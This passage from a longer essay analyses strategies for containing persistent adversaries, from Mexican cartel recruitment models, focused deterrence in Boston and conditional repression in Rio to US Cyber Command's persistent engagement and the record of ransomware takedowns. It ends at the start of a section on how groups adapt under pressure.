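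Research on alcohol prohibition in the United States found that homicides rose with the intensity of enforcement. In Mexico, violence grew after the US and Colombian governments shifted around 2008 from destroying coca crops to intercepting cocaine. Seizures can cause violence in other ways, for example when a cartel that has lost a shipment robs a rival to meet its commitments. That violence would be local and brief, whereas higher profits would raise violence throughout the trade.

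### A model of cartel recruitment in Mexico

Nobody has a list of cartel members, so *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates their number from the cartels' losses. It uses official figures on homicides, missing people and imprisonment from 2012 to 2022, and a list of 150 cartels with their alliances and rivalries, compiled from newspapers and blogs in 2020. It assumes that cartel members made up 10% of the people killed or missing and 5% of those imprisoned.

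In their model, the size of cartel i, written Cᵢ, changes at the rate

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θΣCᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

The first term is recruitment, which is proportional to the cartel's size. The second is arrests. The state arrests a fixed number of members, η, each week, divided among the cartels in proportion to their share of C, the total membership of all cartels. The third is deaths in fights with every other cartel j, where Sᵢⱼ measures how strongly the two are in conflict. The last is a small term for losses from dropouts and internal quarrels, which matter more in large cartels.

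The researchers then searched for the values of ρ, η, θ and ω that best reproduced the recorded losses. By their estimate, the cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 (range 160,000 to 185,000) in 2022. In 2021 they recruited 19,300 people, lost 6,500 to killings and 5,700 to arrest, and gained roughly 7,000 overall. Without at least 350 to 370 recruits a week, they would eventually have collapsed.

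| Scenario | Weekly cartel deaths in 2027 compared with 2022 | Cartel members in 2027 compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +40% | +26% |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% |
| Recruitment halves | −25% | −11% |

The yearly flows explain most of the pattern. Doubling arrests would remove another 5,700 people a year, but the cartels would still grow because their net gain is larger than that. Halving recruitment would keep out 9,650 people a year, enough to make the cartels shrink. It is therefore the larger intervention, and the comparison does not show which of the two would be easier or cheaper to carry out.

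The claim in the paper's abstract that more arrests lead to more homicides is based on comparing 2027 with 2022. Compared with letting trends continue, doubling arrests in the model would cut weekly deaths in 2027 by about 23%, and halving recruitment would cut them by about 46%. Doubling arrests would still leave deaths higher than in 2022.

Large cartels are hard to destroy in the model because it assumes a fixed number of arrests. A member's risk of arrest falls from about 5% a year when there are 115,000 members to 3.3% when there are 175,000. For a single cartel with no rivals, the equation reduces to ρC − η − ωC², and the cartel can sustain itself only if ρ² is at least 4ηω. The number of arrests needed to destroy it (η) therefore rises with the square of its recruitment rate (ρ), so a cartel that recruits 10% faster takes 21% more arrests to eliminate.

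In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, the mathematician Raul Rojas (2023) criticises both the model and its title. The 10% and 5% shares and the 2012 starting figure of 115,000 are guesses. With 150 cartels, the model needs 22,350 numbers to describe who fights whom, and the researchers derived all of them from a single formula and one year's data, although alliances between cartels shift constantly.

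Rojas also shows that the cartels' size cannot be determined from the data. Analysts can use losses to estimate roughly how many recruits the cartels must have found, but 1,000 recruits could be 1% of 100,000 members or 2% of 50,000. This objection is sound, and the estimate of 175,000 members is best treated as an illustration. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues did vary their assumptions, but only over a narrow range.

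The yearly flows are a little more reliable than the total, although they still depend on the guessed shares. Rojas uses them to argue that a government could increase arrests and reduce recruitment at the same time. On the 2021 figures, doing both would shrink the cartels by more than 8,000 members a year.

In an interview with AS/COA, an organisation that follows Latin American politics and business, Prieto-Curiel proposed reducing recruitment through social and rehabilitation programmes, along with penalties for joining a cartel. The research on lost factory jobs suggests that better jobs would help, but no one has shown that any such programme could halve recruitment across a country. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government has instead emphasised arrests, drug seizures and the capture of cartel leaders.

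### Where trafficking goes under pressure

Pressure in one place can move the drug trade to another. The economist Melissa Dell tested this using Mexican local elections. After December 2006, President Felipe Calderón sent the army against the cartels, and mayors from his conservative party, the PAN, tended to support the campaign. Towns where a PAN candidate narrowly won should resemble towns where one narrowly lost, so a later difference in violence probably reflects the mayor's policy.

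Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, found that drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories. The evidence suggested that crackdowns weakened local traffickers and rivals then tried to seize their territory. She also modelled traffickers' cheapest routes across Mexico to the US border. When a PAN victory made a town more costly to cross, the model predicted where the drugs would go instead, and violence rose along those routes.

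Dell's finding is much better evidence of displacement than the growth of jihadist groups in Africa after the Islamic State's defeat in Syria, because Dell could predict where the violence would move before looking for it. A mayor can therefore truthfully report fewer drugs passing through his town while people in another town suffer the displaced violence.

### Choosing what to punish and what to tolerate

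In policing, harm reduction means choosing targets by the deaths, injuries, extortion and fear they cause. Suppose two dealers sell the same amount, but one delivers to regular customers at home and the other holds a street corner with armed teenagers. Police who judge their work by arrests or kilograms seized have no reason to target one before the other. Under harm reduction, they arrest the dealer on the corner first and want his customers to switch to the one who delivers. Arrests don't end the trade because other dealers fill the vacancy, but the police can reduce harm by influencing who fills it.

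The same reasoning applies to places. An open-air market beside a school does more damage than discreet indoor sales, so police may shut down the market and leave the indoor sales alone until they become violent. Harm reduction usually involves settling for what criminologists call "restrictive" deterrence, in which offenders respond to risk by curbing a crime without giving it up. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a review of research on the subject, contrasts this with "absolute" deterrence, in which fear of punishment keeps someone from ever committing the crime.

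The Netherlands tolerates cannabis as a national policy. In 1976 its parliament separated cannabis from drugs it considered far more dangerous, such as heroin, partly to keep cannabis users away from heroin dealers. Selling cannabis remained illegal, but prosecutors do not pursue licensed "coffee shops" that follow published rules. A shop may not advertise, sell hard drugs, cause a nuisance, admit anyone under 18, sell more than five grams to a customer or keep more than 500 grams in stock. Municipalities decide whether to allow any shops at all.

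The policy created what the Dutch call the back-door problem. Coffee shops could sell cannabis at the front, but nobody could lawfully grow it or deliver it to the back, so the tolerated retail trade sent money to criminal suppliers. In 2025 an experiment began requiring coffee shops in ten municipalities to buy from licensed growers.

The Dutch worry much more about organised crime than they did when tolerated markets looked like the main problem. Gunmen killed Derk Wiersum, the lawyer for a key prosecution witness, in Amsterdam in 2019, and the crime reporter Peter R. de Vries, who was advising the same witness, in 2021. In 2024 a court sentenced Ridouan Taghi, the leader of the gang the witness had testified against, to life in prison for ordering other murders. Some police officers and politicians have warned that the country is becoming a "narco-state".

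Coffee shops are a poor explanation for this violence. Taghi's gang traded cocaine, which the Netherlands has never tolerated, and cocaine comes through the country largely because Rotterdam is Europe's biggest port. But decades of illegal cannabis growing gave Dutch criminals money and experience in smuggling and laundering. Tolerating a product's sale while outlawing its supply reduces harm to users without reducing suppliers' income.

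### Operation Ceasefire in Boston

Focused deterrence means telling named groups that specified violence will bring certain punishment, and offering help to those who stop. It began with Operation Ceasefire in Boston in the mid-1990s, when the city was suffering a wave of gun killings among young people. Researchers found that about 1,300 gang members, fewer than 1% of Bostonians of their age, were responsible for at least 60% of the killings of young people. The programme then worked roughly like this:

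1. Police, probation officers and youth workers drew up a list of the violent gangs, their members and their feuds.
2. They called gang members to meetings with police, prosecutors, social workers and clergy, and told them that a shooting by any member would bring a crackdown on the whole gang.
3. At the same meetings, social workers and clergy offered help with jobs, treatment and schooling.
4. When a gang went on shooting, the agencies used every legal means available against all its members, from drug arrests and old warrants to strict probation checks and federal charges.
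5. They then told the other gangs what had happened and why.

The authorities cracked down on a gang when one of its members shot someone. Gangs that sold drugs but shot nobody faced ordinary policing, and the authorities did not demand that any gang disband. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019), in *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, describe this approach as "retail deterrence", a threat advertised directly to a small audience. Criminals respond to the risk they perceive, so the threat can deter them only if they know about it.

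Punishing the group also gives its members a reason to restrain one another. Research on Chicago's illegal gun markets, cited in the review, found that gangs kept firearms from their younger and more impulsive members because they expected police to respond to gun violence. When every gang has received the same warning, a member who fears his rivals will shoot first also has somewhat less reason to shoot.

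The programme's evaluators estimated that monthly killings of young people in Boston fell by 63% after it began. But killings were also falling in many American cities at the time, and the evaluators had to compare Boston with other cities because it had no untreated area to serve as a control.

### Concentrating a limited threat

A crackdown takes months of work, and no city could mount one against every gang at once. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of drug and crime policy, argued that police could still deter everyone by concentrating on a few offenders at a time. *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, a 2009 paper by Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, says in its abstract that concentrated sanctions, especially after a warning, can "tip" a group of offenders from a high rate of violations to a low one with less punishment than random enforcement would need.

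Suppose a city has ten gangs. Each gains 4 units a month, in territory or respect, from being violent, and loses 10 units if it is hit by a crackdown. The police can mount one crackdown a month and choose the target at random from the gangs that were violent.

| Violent gangs | Chance that a violent gang is hit | Expected loss | Does violence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | Yes |
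| 3 | 33% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | No |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | No |

If all ten gangs are violent, they stay violent despite monthly police crackdowns, but if only one or two are violent, the same police force is enough to make them stop and the city stays quiet. The difficulty is getting from ten violent gangs down to one or two.

Kleiman proposes ranking the gangs and announcing that each month's crackdown will fall on the highest-ranked gang that commits violence. Gang 1 now faces a certain loss of 10 for a gain of 4, so it stops. Gang 2 knows that Gang 1 will stop and that it would therefore be the target if it committed violence, so it stops as well. The same reasoning applies to each gang down to Gang 10. If they all follow it, violence ends and the police never have to carry out a crackdown.

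Real gangs don't control their members perfectly. Suppose each gang that is trying to stay quiet still has a 5% chance each month that a reckless member commits a shooting. The police can crack down on Gang 10 only in a month when none of the nine gangs above it has slipped, which has a 0.95⁹, or 63%, chance of happening. Gang 10's expected loss from deliberate violence is then 6.3, so it still stays quiet. The police would need a crackdown in about 40% of months, compared with every month before. If the chance of a slip is 10%, however, Gang 10's expected loss falls to 3.9, and it goes back to violence. A limited threat can therefore deter many groups at once only if slips are rare, and it stops deterring the lowest-ranked groups first.

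The method also relies on the police knowing which gang was responsible for the violence, and on each gang believing that the others believe the threat. In practice, police begin with one or two gangs while the rest watch. During that time, people living near a gang that is low on the police's list of targets get less protection than their neighbours, which is hard for a mayor to defend.

### How well focused deterrence works

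The 2019 review by Braga and colleagues covered 24 evaluations, all but one from the United States. Nineteen reported at least one noteworthy reduction in crime. Programmes aimed at gangs had the largest effects, followed by those aimed at individual repeat offenders and then those aimed at drug markets.

In a drug-market programme, police arrest the violent dealers at once and suspend the cases against the others. The non-violent dealers attend a meeting with their families, officials and local leaders, who offer services and job opportunities and warn them that their cases will go ahead if they deal again. The review attributes the weaker results to poor implementation. The market itself may also contribute, because dealers must give up their income while the customers remain, whereas a gang can stop shooting and keep its income.

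None of the 24 studies in the review was a randomised trial. Cities usually start such programmes when killings are unusually high, and such numbers tend to fall anyway, so without random assignment evaluators can mistake that fall for an effect of the programme. The better-designed studies found smaller effects.

Researchers have since tested focused deterrence in randomised trials. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) pooled 50 evaluations, nine of them randomised. Crime was 23% lower in the treated groups than in the comparison groups overall, and 16% lower in the randomised trials. The 16% figure is the safer estimate because the other studies lacked random assignment. Braga was also one of the researchers behind the Boston programme, which is another reason for caution. Still, the effect is probably real, since it was smaller in the randomised trials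 but did not disappear.

The 2019 review also found no significant displacement of crime into neighbouring areas, and some sign that the benefits spread there. Dell's result does not contradict this, because a cocaine shipment can take another road, but a feud between two Boston gangs is tied to particular people and streets and cannot easily move across town.

### Conditional repression in Rio and Mexico

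Lessing applies similar reasoning to groups strong enough to fight the state. He wanted to explain why cartels sometimes attack police and soldiers, even though they don't seek to overthrow governments and such attacks attract the attention that most criminals try to avoid. He calls repression conditional when the state represses violent cartels more than nonviolent ones.

His answer starts with bribes. A police officer who can arrest a trafficker can also take money to let him go. The boss of Rio de Janeiro's largest favela, or informal settlement, reported paying half his revenue in bribes, and an arrested boss in the Mexican state of Veracruz testified to paying $2.5 million a month, about 75% of his revenue. When a government orders a crackdown, arrest becomes a more serious threat and corrupt officers can charge more. The trafficker can push the price back down by threatening to kill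 officers who refuse a smaller bribe. A crackdown can therefore make violence against a corrupt police force more profitable.

A cartel compares its losses with and without violence. If it loses 80 a month to raids whether or not it shoots at the police, shooting adds nothing to its losses. If it loses 20 when peaceful and 80 when violent, shooting adds 60. A government that raises the cartel's losses from 80 to 120 whether or not it is violent is harsher, but gives it no reason to stop shooting.

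Rio's police killed 1,330 civilians in armed confrontations in 2007. The following year the state government began a policy called Pacification. It occupied key favelas with very large forces, barely firing a shot, and focused more on ending armed control of the streets than on stopping the drug trade. Cartels that avoided confrontation could keep selling drugs more quietly, and violence between cartels and the state fell by 68%, to its lowest level in a decade.

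The single party that ruled Mexico for most of the twentieth century largely left alone criminal groups that paid bribes and avoided bloodshed, according to InSight Crime, a news organisation that covers organised crime in the Americas. This arrangement broke down as elections became competitive in the 1990s. President Felipe Calderón later promised to pursue every cartel "without distinction". By the end of his term, cartels had committed some 70,000 killings, and killings in fights between cartels and the state had risen tenfold.

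Two cases cannot settle the matter, and Lessing does not claim that conditionality explains everything in Mexico's many-sided war. His argument also covers only a minority of the deaths there, because traffickers killing one another account for about 88% of drug-related homicides. Castillo and Kronick address those killings and find that a government can deter fights between cartels by punishing the one that broke the peace. Cracking down on every cartel whenever violence rises can make the fighting worse, because the innocent cartels suffer as much as the guilty one and higher drug prices give them all more to fight over. The government therefore needs to know who started the fight, but a cartel has good reason to make its own attack look like a rival's.

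### What these policies concede

Critics object that such policies license crime. Rojas accuses the Mexican government of letting cartels operate as long as they do not attack the military or kill too many civilians, and cites 32,223 homicides in 2022 as the result. His objection is strong against tolerance alone, because a government that merely avoids confrontation gives cartels no reason to limit their violence. Conditional repression also requires the state to punish violent groups heavily and reliably.

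Part of the objection holds even when the threat is real. Gangs can extort people for years through threats alone, so a gang may meet the police's condition and still terrorise a neighbourhood. Police who publish which crimes they will punish first also reveal which ones they will mostly overlook. Police overlook some crimes anyway when they have too few officers, but the victims of those crimes may reasonably resent seeing it written down.

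Lessing concedes that conditional repression leaves cartels better off, and that no policy can minimise corruption, cartel profits and violence at once. The groups that gain most are those that can control their own members. In São Paulo, homicides have fallen steeply since about 2000, and many researchers partly credit the PCC, a prison gang that suppressed killing in areas it controlled. The PCC has since become Brazil's most powerful criminal organisation. A disciplined gang can also hide its violence, for instance by making bodies disappear, in which case a falling homicide count overstates the improvement.

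Israel made a similar mistake about Hamas, taking the group's restraint as a sign that it had accepted its limits while Hamas grew stronger. The danger is smaller with cartels, because they want money and mostly don't benefit from a war with the state. But a later government that decides to confront such a gang will face a richer and better-organised enemy.

The best-supported objection to these policies is that they collapse when politics changes. Rio extended Pacification to more favelas than it had trained police to hold, officers tortured and killed a resident of the largest one in 2013, and the state ran out of money. In 2019, under a governor who had campaigned on shooting armed suspects on sight, Rio's police killed 1,814 people, more than in 2007. In October 2025, a single raid on two groups of favelas left about 120 people dead.

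Boston's programme was cheaper and had the support of police, clergy and residents, but it depended on a few people who kept the agencies working together. After they moved on, the city let it lapse around 2000. Gang killings rose in the following years, and Boston restarted Operation Ceasefire in 2007.

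## Persistent engagement in military cyber operations

Boston's police could warn gang members in person because they could identify and arrest them. Russian and Chinese government hackers are beyond the reach of American police, and by 2018 the United States had concluded that threats alone would not stop them. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, had mostly prepared to respond to a serious attack until it adopted persistent engagement that year.

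### Why Cyber Command stopped waiting

The attacks behind the change did great damage, but the United States did not treat any of them as an act of war. Chinese hackers copied the records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel agency. Russian operatives interfered in the 2016 presidential election. In 2017 Russia's military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. In the summary of its new cyber strategy, the Department of Defense (2018) wrote that competitors deterred from armed conflict were instead using cyberspace to steal technology and disrupt government and business.

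Cyber Command had set out its answer in a vision document that spring, which said the command would seize and keep the initiative and operate as close as possible to the origin of hostile activity. In September, the Pentagon's strategy made this policy under the name "defend forward", which means disrupting malicious activity at its source, even when it falls below armed conflict. The 2015 strategy had directed the department to "be prepared" to defend the country, and War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* treats the removal of those words as a sign of the new urgency. Defend forward is the policy that lets the command carry out persistent engagement, its way of operating, outside its own networks.

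New rules made the policy workable. In August 2018 a presidential directive let the Pentagon approve many operations without the long interagency consultation that earlier rules had required. Congress also classed secret military operations in cyberspace as a traditional military activity, which removed a legal doubt.

### The theory behind continuous contact

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett worked out the theory most fully in their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Goldman and Harknett had both worked with Cyber Command while it was developing the doctrine, so the theory partly describes a policy they helped to shape.

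The theory of persistent engagement starts from the fact that networks connect almost everyone. A state's hackers can reach a rival's systems at any time, and those systems always contain flaws, though the particular flaws change with the software. A state can therefore gain by exploiting flaws without threatening anyone or demanding anything, as when a spy copies the plans of an aircraft. *How strategy must align* (2023), a briefing on the theory, calls this a "cyber fait accompli", a limited gain that one side takes at another's expense and then keeps. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this describes most state behaviour in cyberspace better than ideas about coercion, such as deterrence or brinkmanship.

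Small cyber thefts are hard to deter. Suppose that each theft does the victim 2 units of harm and that retaliating, counting the risk of a wider conflict, would do 10. Retaliating against any single theft would leave the victim worse off, and the thief knows it, but 50 thefts do 100 units of harm. According to persistent engagement theory, the defender's best course is to make each theft harder by finding the flaw first, exposing the thief's tools or disrupting the computers he works from. New flaws keep appearing, so a defender who pauses lets attackers regain the initiative.

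Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, reserve deterrence for crises and war and recommend continuous action below that level. They regard better protection of federal networks as necessary but insufficient. They expect rivals to learn from repeated encounters which actions the other side will tolerate, and so settle into a limited and more predictable "agreed competition".

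Nobody expects persistent engagement to defeat Russia's or China's intelligence services, which can replace tools and staff from a national budget. Unlike Israel's "mowing the grass", the doctrine has no periods of restraint between operations.

In persistent engagement, militaries act without waiting for an attack and mainly target the means of hacking. Retaliation, by contrast, responds to a particular attack and may strike anything the attacker values, such as a bank or a military base. Ordinary network defence stays inside the defender's own systems, where staff fix flaws and remove intruders. Police takedowns rest on criminal law, with warrants to seize servers and charges against the people who ran them.

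### Cyber Command's operations

On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2018, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff had posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 campaign. Press reports said the interruption lasted about a day, while officials counted votes. By 2020 people linked to the agency were running fake accounts through Ghana and had set up a false news site that hired American freelancers. The agency's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, lost most of his businesses after his mutiny in 2023, but other Russian contractors continued the same kind of work.

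American officials said the operation had stopped Russia from disrupting the election, according to The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019). An article in Lawfare said more cautiously that the operation appeared to have reduced the risk, with no apparent blowback. It quoted Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar and a leading critic of the doctrine, who wrote that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you". A two-day pause is valuable if an election falls on one of those days. But outsiders don't know what the company's staff would have posted during the pause, so they can't say how much harm the operation prevented.

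In hunt-forward missions, Cyber Command sends a small team to search another country's networks for intruders, at that government's invitation. By 2023 it had carried out several dozen of these missions in more than 20 countries, including one in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion. The command gives the malicious software it finds to the host and publishes some of it, so that security companies can block it everywhere and the intruders have to build replacements. There are no public figures on how long that takes. The missions also miss some intrusions, including one in which Russian intelligence spent much of 2020 inside US agencies and companies after tampering with updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. The security company FireEye discovered that intrusion.

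TrickBot was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, whose operators sold access to ransomware gangs. In September and October 2020, Cyber Command sent infected computers false instructions that cut them off from the operators. Microsoft separately obtained a court order and, with partners abroad, disabled most of the servers behind the botnet. The officials involved wanted to reduce the risk of ransomware during the November election and did not expect to destroy TrickBot. Its operators restored some control within days and rented new servers. In late October, US agencies warned that a ransomware gang linked to TrickBot was attacking hospitals. The botnet ran until February 2022, by which time its operators had moved to other software.

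### Police takedowns and their recovery times

Police forces have gone after the same criminal economy with more legal power and usually more time to prepare. Operation Endgame, a European-led series of raids that began in May 2024, targets the programs that ransomware gangs use to first get into a victim's network.

| Target | What the operation disrupted | Time until activity resumed | What replaced it |
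|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, autumn 2020 | Control of infected computers, most known servers | Days to weeks | Same operators, later using other software |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Several hundred servers, and the software on victims' computers | About 10 months | TrickBot and Qakbot, then a smaller Emotet |
| LockBit, February 2024 | 34 servers, its website, its partners' anonymity | 5 days for a new website, about 19 months for a major new version | RansomHub, then Qilin and Akira |
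| Operation Endgame, from May 2024 | More than 100 servers and 2,000 web domains in the first round | About 5 months for Bumblebee, one of the programs | Other access programs, some of them targets of later rounds |

The police and companies that ran the operations supplied most of the figures on damage, and security researchers used new infections and websites to date the recoveries. A criminal group can operate for some time before researchers notice it, so the true recovery times may be shorter.

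Emotet stayed offline longer than the other botnets because police in eight countries jointly seized control of its servers and used them to remove the software from victims' machines. Its operators therefore had to find new victims as well as new servers. They got help from TrickBot, which had survived an earlier, partial takedown. In November 2021, TrickBot's remaining infected computers began distributing a new version of Emotet.

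LockBit depended on affiliates, freelance criminals who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms. Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over LockBit's website and used it to publish details of the operation and to show that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. By May 2024 they had named its alleged leader. According to the agency, active affiliates fell from 194 to 69. A criminal business can replace its servers cheaply, but it also has to win back its partners' trust. Some affiliates joined rival gangs, so much of the market changed hands, as it did when other cartels succeeded Medellín.

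If a team needed two years to prepare a takedown and each takedown kept a botnet down for ten months, one team would suppress the botnet for less than half the time. Suppressing it permanently would take at least three teams working in rotation. Endgame's organisers have moved in this direction by repeating the raids, with further rounds in May and November 2025. Even so, DanaBot, a program they hit in May 2025, was back by November.

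### What ransomware payments show

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates annual payments to ransomware gangs. Other companies count the victims named on "leak sites", where gangs publish stolen data to press for payment.

| Year | Estimated payments | Victims named on leak sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.0 billion | about 2,600 |
| 2022 | $0.6 billion | about 2,700 |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 4,000–5,000 |
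| 2024 | $0.9 billion | 5,000–6,000 |
| 2025 | $0.8 billion | 7,000–8,000 |

Chainalysis raises its estimates as it identifies more criminal accounts, so the latest figure will probably grow.

Ransomware payments fell in 2022 largely because Russia's invasion of Ukraine divided Conti, then a leading gang, and made companies afraid that paying would break sanctions. Takedowns had little to do with it. In January 2023 the FBI shut down Hive, another large gang, after months inside its network, but payments reached a record that year. The best evidence for disruption comes from 2024, when payments fell by about a third in the second half of the year. By then LockBit had been badly damaged, and its rival BlackCat, which the FBI had disrupted in December 2023, had closed after cheating its own affiliates.

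But victims had been growing less willing to pay for years. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, found that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and about 25% in late 2024. Better backups explain part of this, as do doubts about whether criminals delete stolen data after payment. Ransom payments would have fallen without any takedowns, so disruption probably caused some of the 2024 fall but not most of the change since 2019.

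The rise in named victims is also less alarming than it looks, because gangs mostly name victims who refuse to pay. If 10,000 attacks occur each year and the share of victims who pay falls from 40% to 25%, the number of non-payers rises from 6,000 to 7,500 with no increase in attacks. However, the count has nearly tripled since 2021, which is more than this effect alone can explain. Takedowns have probably made ransomware less profitable per attack without making attacks rarer. These figures are weak evidence of how well Cyber Command's operations work, because it has joined in against only some of the gangs and its main opponents are governments.

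### The risk of escalation

In *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* (2018), Jason Healey argued that Cyber Command's vision took no account of the chance that its approach would fail and lead to dangerous mistakes. Healey later described the disagreement in terms of feedback in *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence*. Supporters expect American counterattacks to work like a thermostat, bringing rivals back towards restraint, while critics fear that each counterattack will provoke a larger one. Healey and Caudill (2020) judged that the gains would probably be smaller than Cyber Command expected and that the operations were more likely to encourage attacks than discourage them.

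Supporters reply that the predicted escalation has not happened, as The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* argues. Healey's own work with Jervis (2020) gives them some support, finding at least as much evidence that cyber capabilities reduce international crises as that they cause or worsen them. The main public case of a military strike in response to hacking was Israel's 2019 attack on a building used by Hamas hackers, which was emptied beforehand after an Israeli warning.

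In September 2026, Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder offered a new argument, that cyber conflict may have stayed limited because the great powers were avoiding war in general. In that case, it could worsen as other crises multiply (Healey and Snyder 2026, *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*). They also doubt that rivals can learn each other's limits by attacking each other. American officials see sanctions, press reports and military hacking as separate matters, but the Russian president blamed the United States for the leaked Panama Papers and for the exposure of Russian doping in sport. US intelligence agencies thought this was one of his reasons for interfering in the 2016 election.

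The war with Iran fits their account better than the doctrine's. Analysts cited in The National's *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals* (2026) say Iran-linked attacks on the United States have risen sharply since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Handala, a group that experts connect to Iran, broke into the FBI director's personal email and attacked Stryker, a medical technology company. Eight years of continuous contact had evidently not removed Iran's ability to mount such attacks when it wanted to. The rise isn't evidence that persistent engagement provokes attacks, because the bombing caused it.

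### Acting in allies' networks

Hackers often work through rented or hijacked computers in third countries, so disrupting an attack at its source can mean breaking into a computer in Germany or the Netherlands. In 2016, when Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda, US officials argued over whether to notify the allies where the servers were located. Governments also disagree on the law. Britain said in 2018 that international law contains no specific rule against such intrusions, while France said in 2019 that they can violate its sovereignty.

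The Pentagon's answer to the sovereignty problem is to work with the host state. Hunt-forward missions need an invitation, and the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy endorses the principle that states should not let others use their territory for wrongful cyber activity. In the Emotet operation, police in each country seized the servers there under their own law, which avoided the problem. But consultation takes time, and many intruders switch machines within days. It also gives more people the chance to leak the plan, so it suits a two-year investigation better than an attack in progress.

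In Lawfare, the cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin raises a related objection, asking why any nation couldn't use persistent engagement to promote its own preferred norms. There is no strong answer within the theory, because its description of how states gain applies equally to all of them. Supporters can fairly reply that China and Russia were already operating this way before 2018, and that American restraint had not persuaded them to stop.

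### Showing a cumulative effect

The Pentagon has long said that persistent engagement works. One of its news articles was headlined *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says*, and the *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) cites a "significant number" of operations since 2018. Healey and Snyder object that listing operations does not show results. They see no obvious fall in the number or severity of state attacks after eight years, and they compare the operations to covering fire that keeps an adversary's head down. They also complain that Cyber Command never said how long success would take or what failure would look like, so disappointing results can always justify doing more.

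Supporters can answer that attacks might have been much worse without the operations, and that the best evidence is secret. Both points may be true, but supporters could say the same of a policy that had no effect. The National Interest article lists new legal authorities among the strategy's unexpected effects, but these changed what Washington allowed its own forces to do and do not show that its rivals behaved differently. A fairer test is possible for a single operation that aims to delay a rival for a fixed period, as the 2018 election operation did, because its planners can state the period in advance and check afterwards whether the delay lasted that long. Choosing indicators for a whole campaign is harder.

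Healey and Snyder prefer diplomacy backed by stronger defences. They point to the steep drop in China's theft of American trade secrets after sustained pressure from President Obama. But FireEye found that the decline began in 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on such theft, and attributed it partly to a reorganisation of China's army. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

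### US policy in 2026

The United States has responded to the doubts by expanding the policy. Its national cyber strategy of March 2026 treats offensive operations as a routine tool of government. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) calls this an evolution, because the Biden administration had also kept persistent engagement. The change in aims may matter more. Healey and Snyder distinguish a balanced competition, which both sides expect to continue, from a competition for dominance, in which each hopes eventually to impose its rules. The theory of persistent engagement leans towards the first, but the Pentagon's senior cyber official, Katie Sutton, has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain", an aim that rivals have more reason to resist.

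The United States now uses the same approach against criminals. On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations, under officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Vetted private companies may carry out approved operations under government supervision (Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program*, 2026). CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether it succeeds. Private firms would add capacity but would also increase the chance of a mistake on a computer in an allied country.

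The FBI published its first cyber strategy on 9 September. An analyst quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy* welcomed the strategy's emphasis on disruption over prosecution and counted forcing criminals to rebuild as a success. The record of takedowns supports that view only if police act again before the criminals finish rebuilding.

In a strategy published on 26 October, the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that there is "no guarantee" a strong defence will eliminate intrusions. The agency also promised a method for measuring outcomes within 180 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

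Cyber Command does not have enough people to maintain continuous contact. Sutton said in September that requests for cyber operations far exceed what the Pentagon's forces can carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). A reorganisation called Cybercom 2.0 is supposed to produce more skilled staff, but training them takes years.

Even the mission that began the doctrine's public record has proved hard to sustain. Since 2020, a joint team from Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had worked against foreign interference before each national election. In April 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both, told lawmakers he did not know whether anyone had set up the team for that year's congressional elections. The Pentagon's order to protect them is dated 22 September, about six weeks before the vote, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues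 Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*. Andrew Schoka, who worked at Cyber Command during the 2020 campaign, warned that such work takes months to plan and has much of its effect well before election day, according to a CNN report relayed in Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA*.

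## How groups learn and change under pressure

Pressure changes armed groups and cartels. The third premise of the managed-threat argument is that these changes do not make the adversary more dangerous. This could be false for three reasons. Survivors can learn from the mistakes of captured colleagues. Police tend to catch careless members first, which can change the group even if nobody learns. The group can also reorganise into smaller or looser networks, so that each arrest reveals less. A defender needs to know which of these is happening because they call for different responses. For example, new police methods make old lessons useless, but they don't bring back the careless members who were easy to catch.

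### Competitive adaptation

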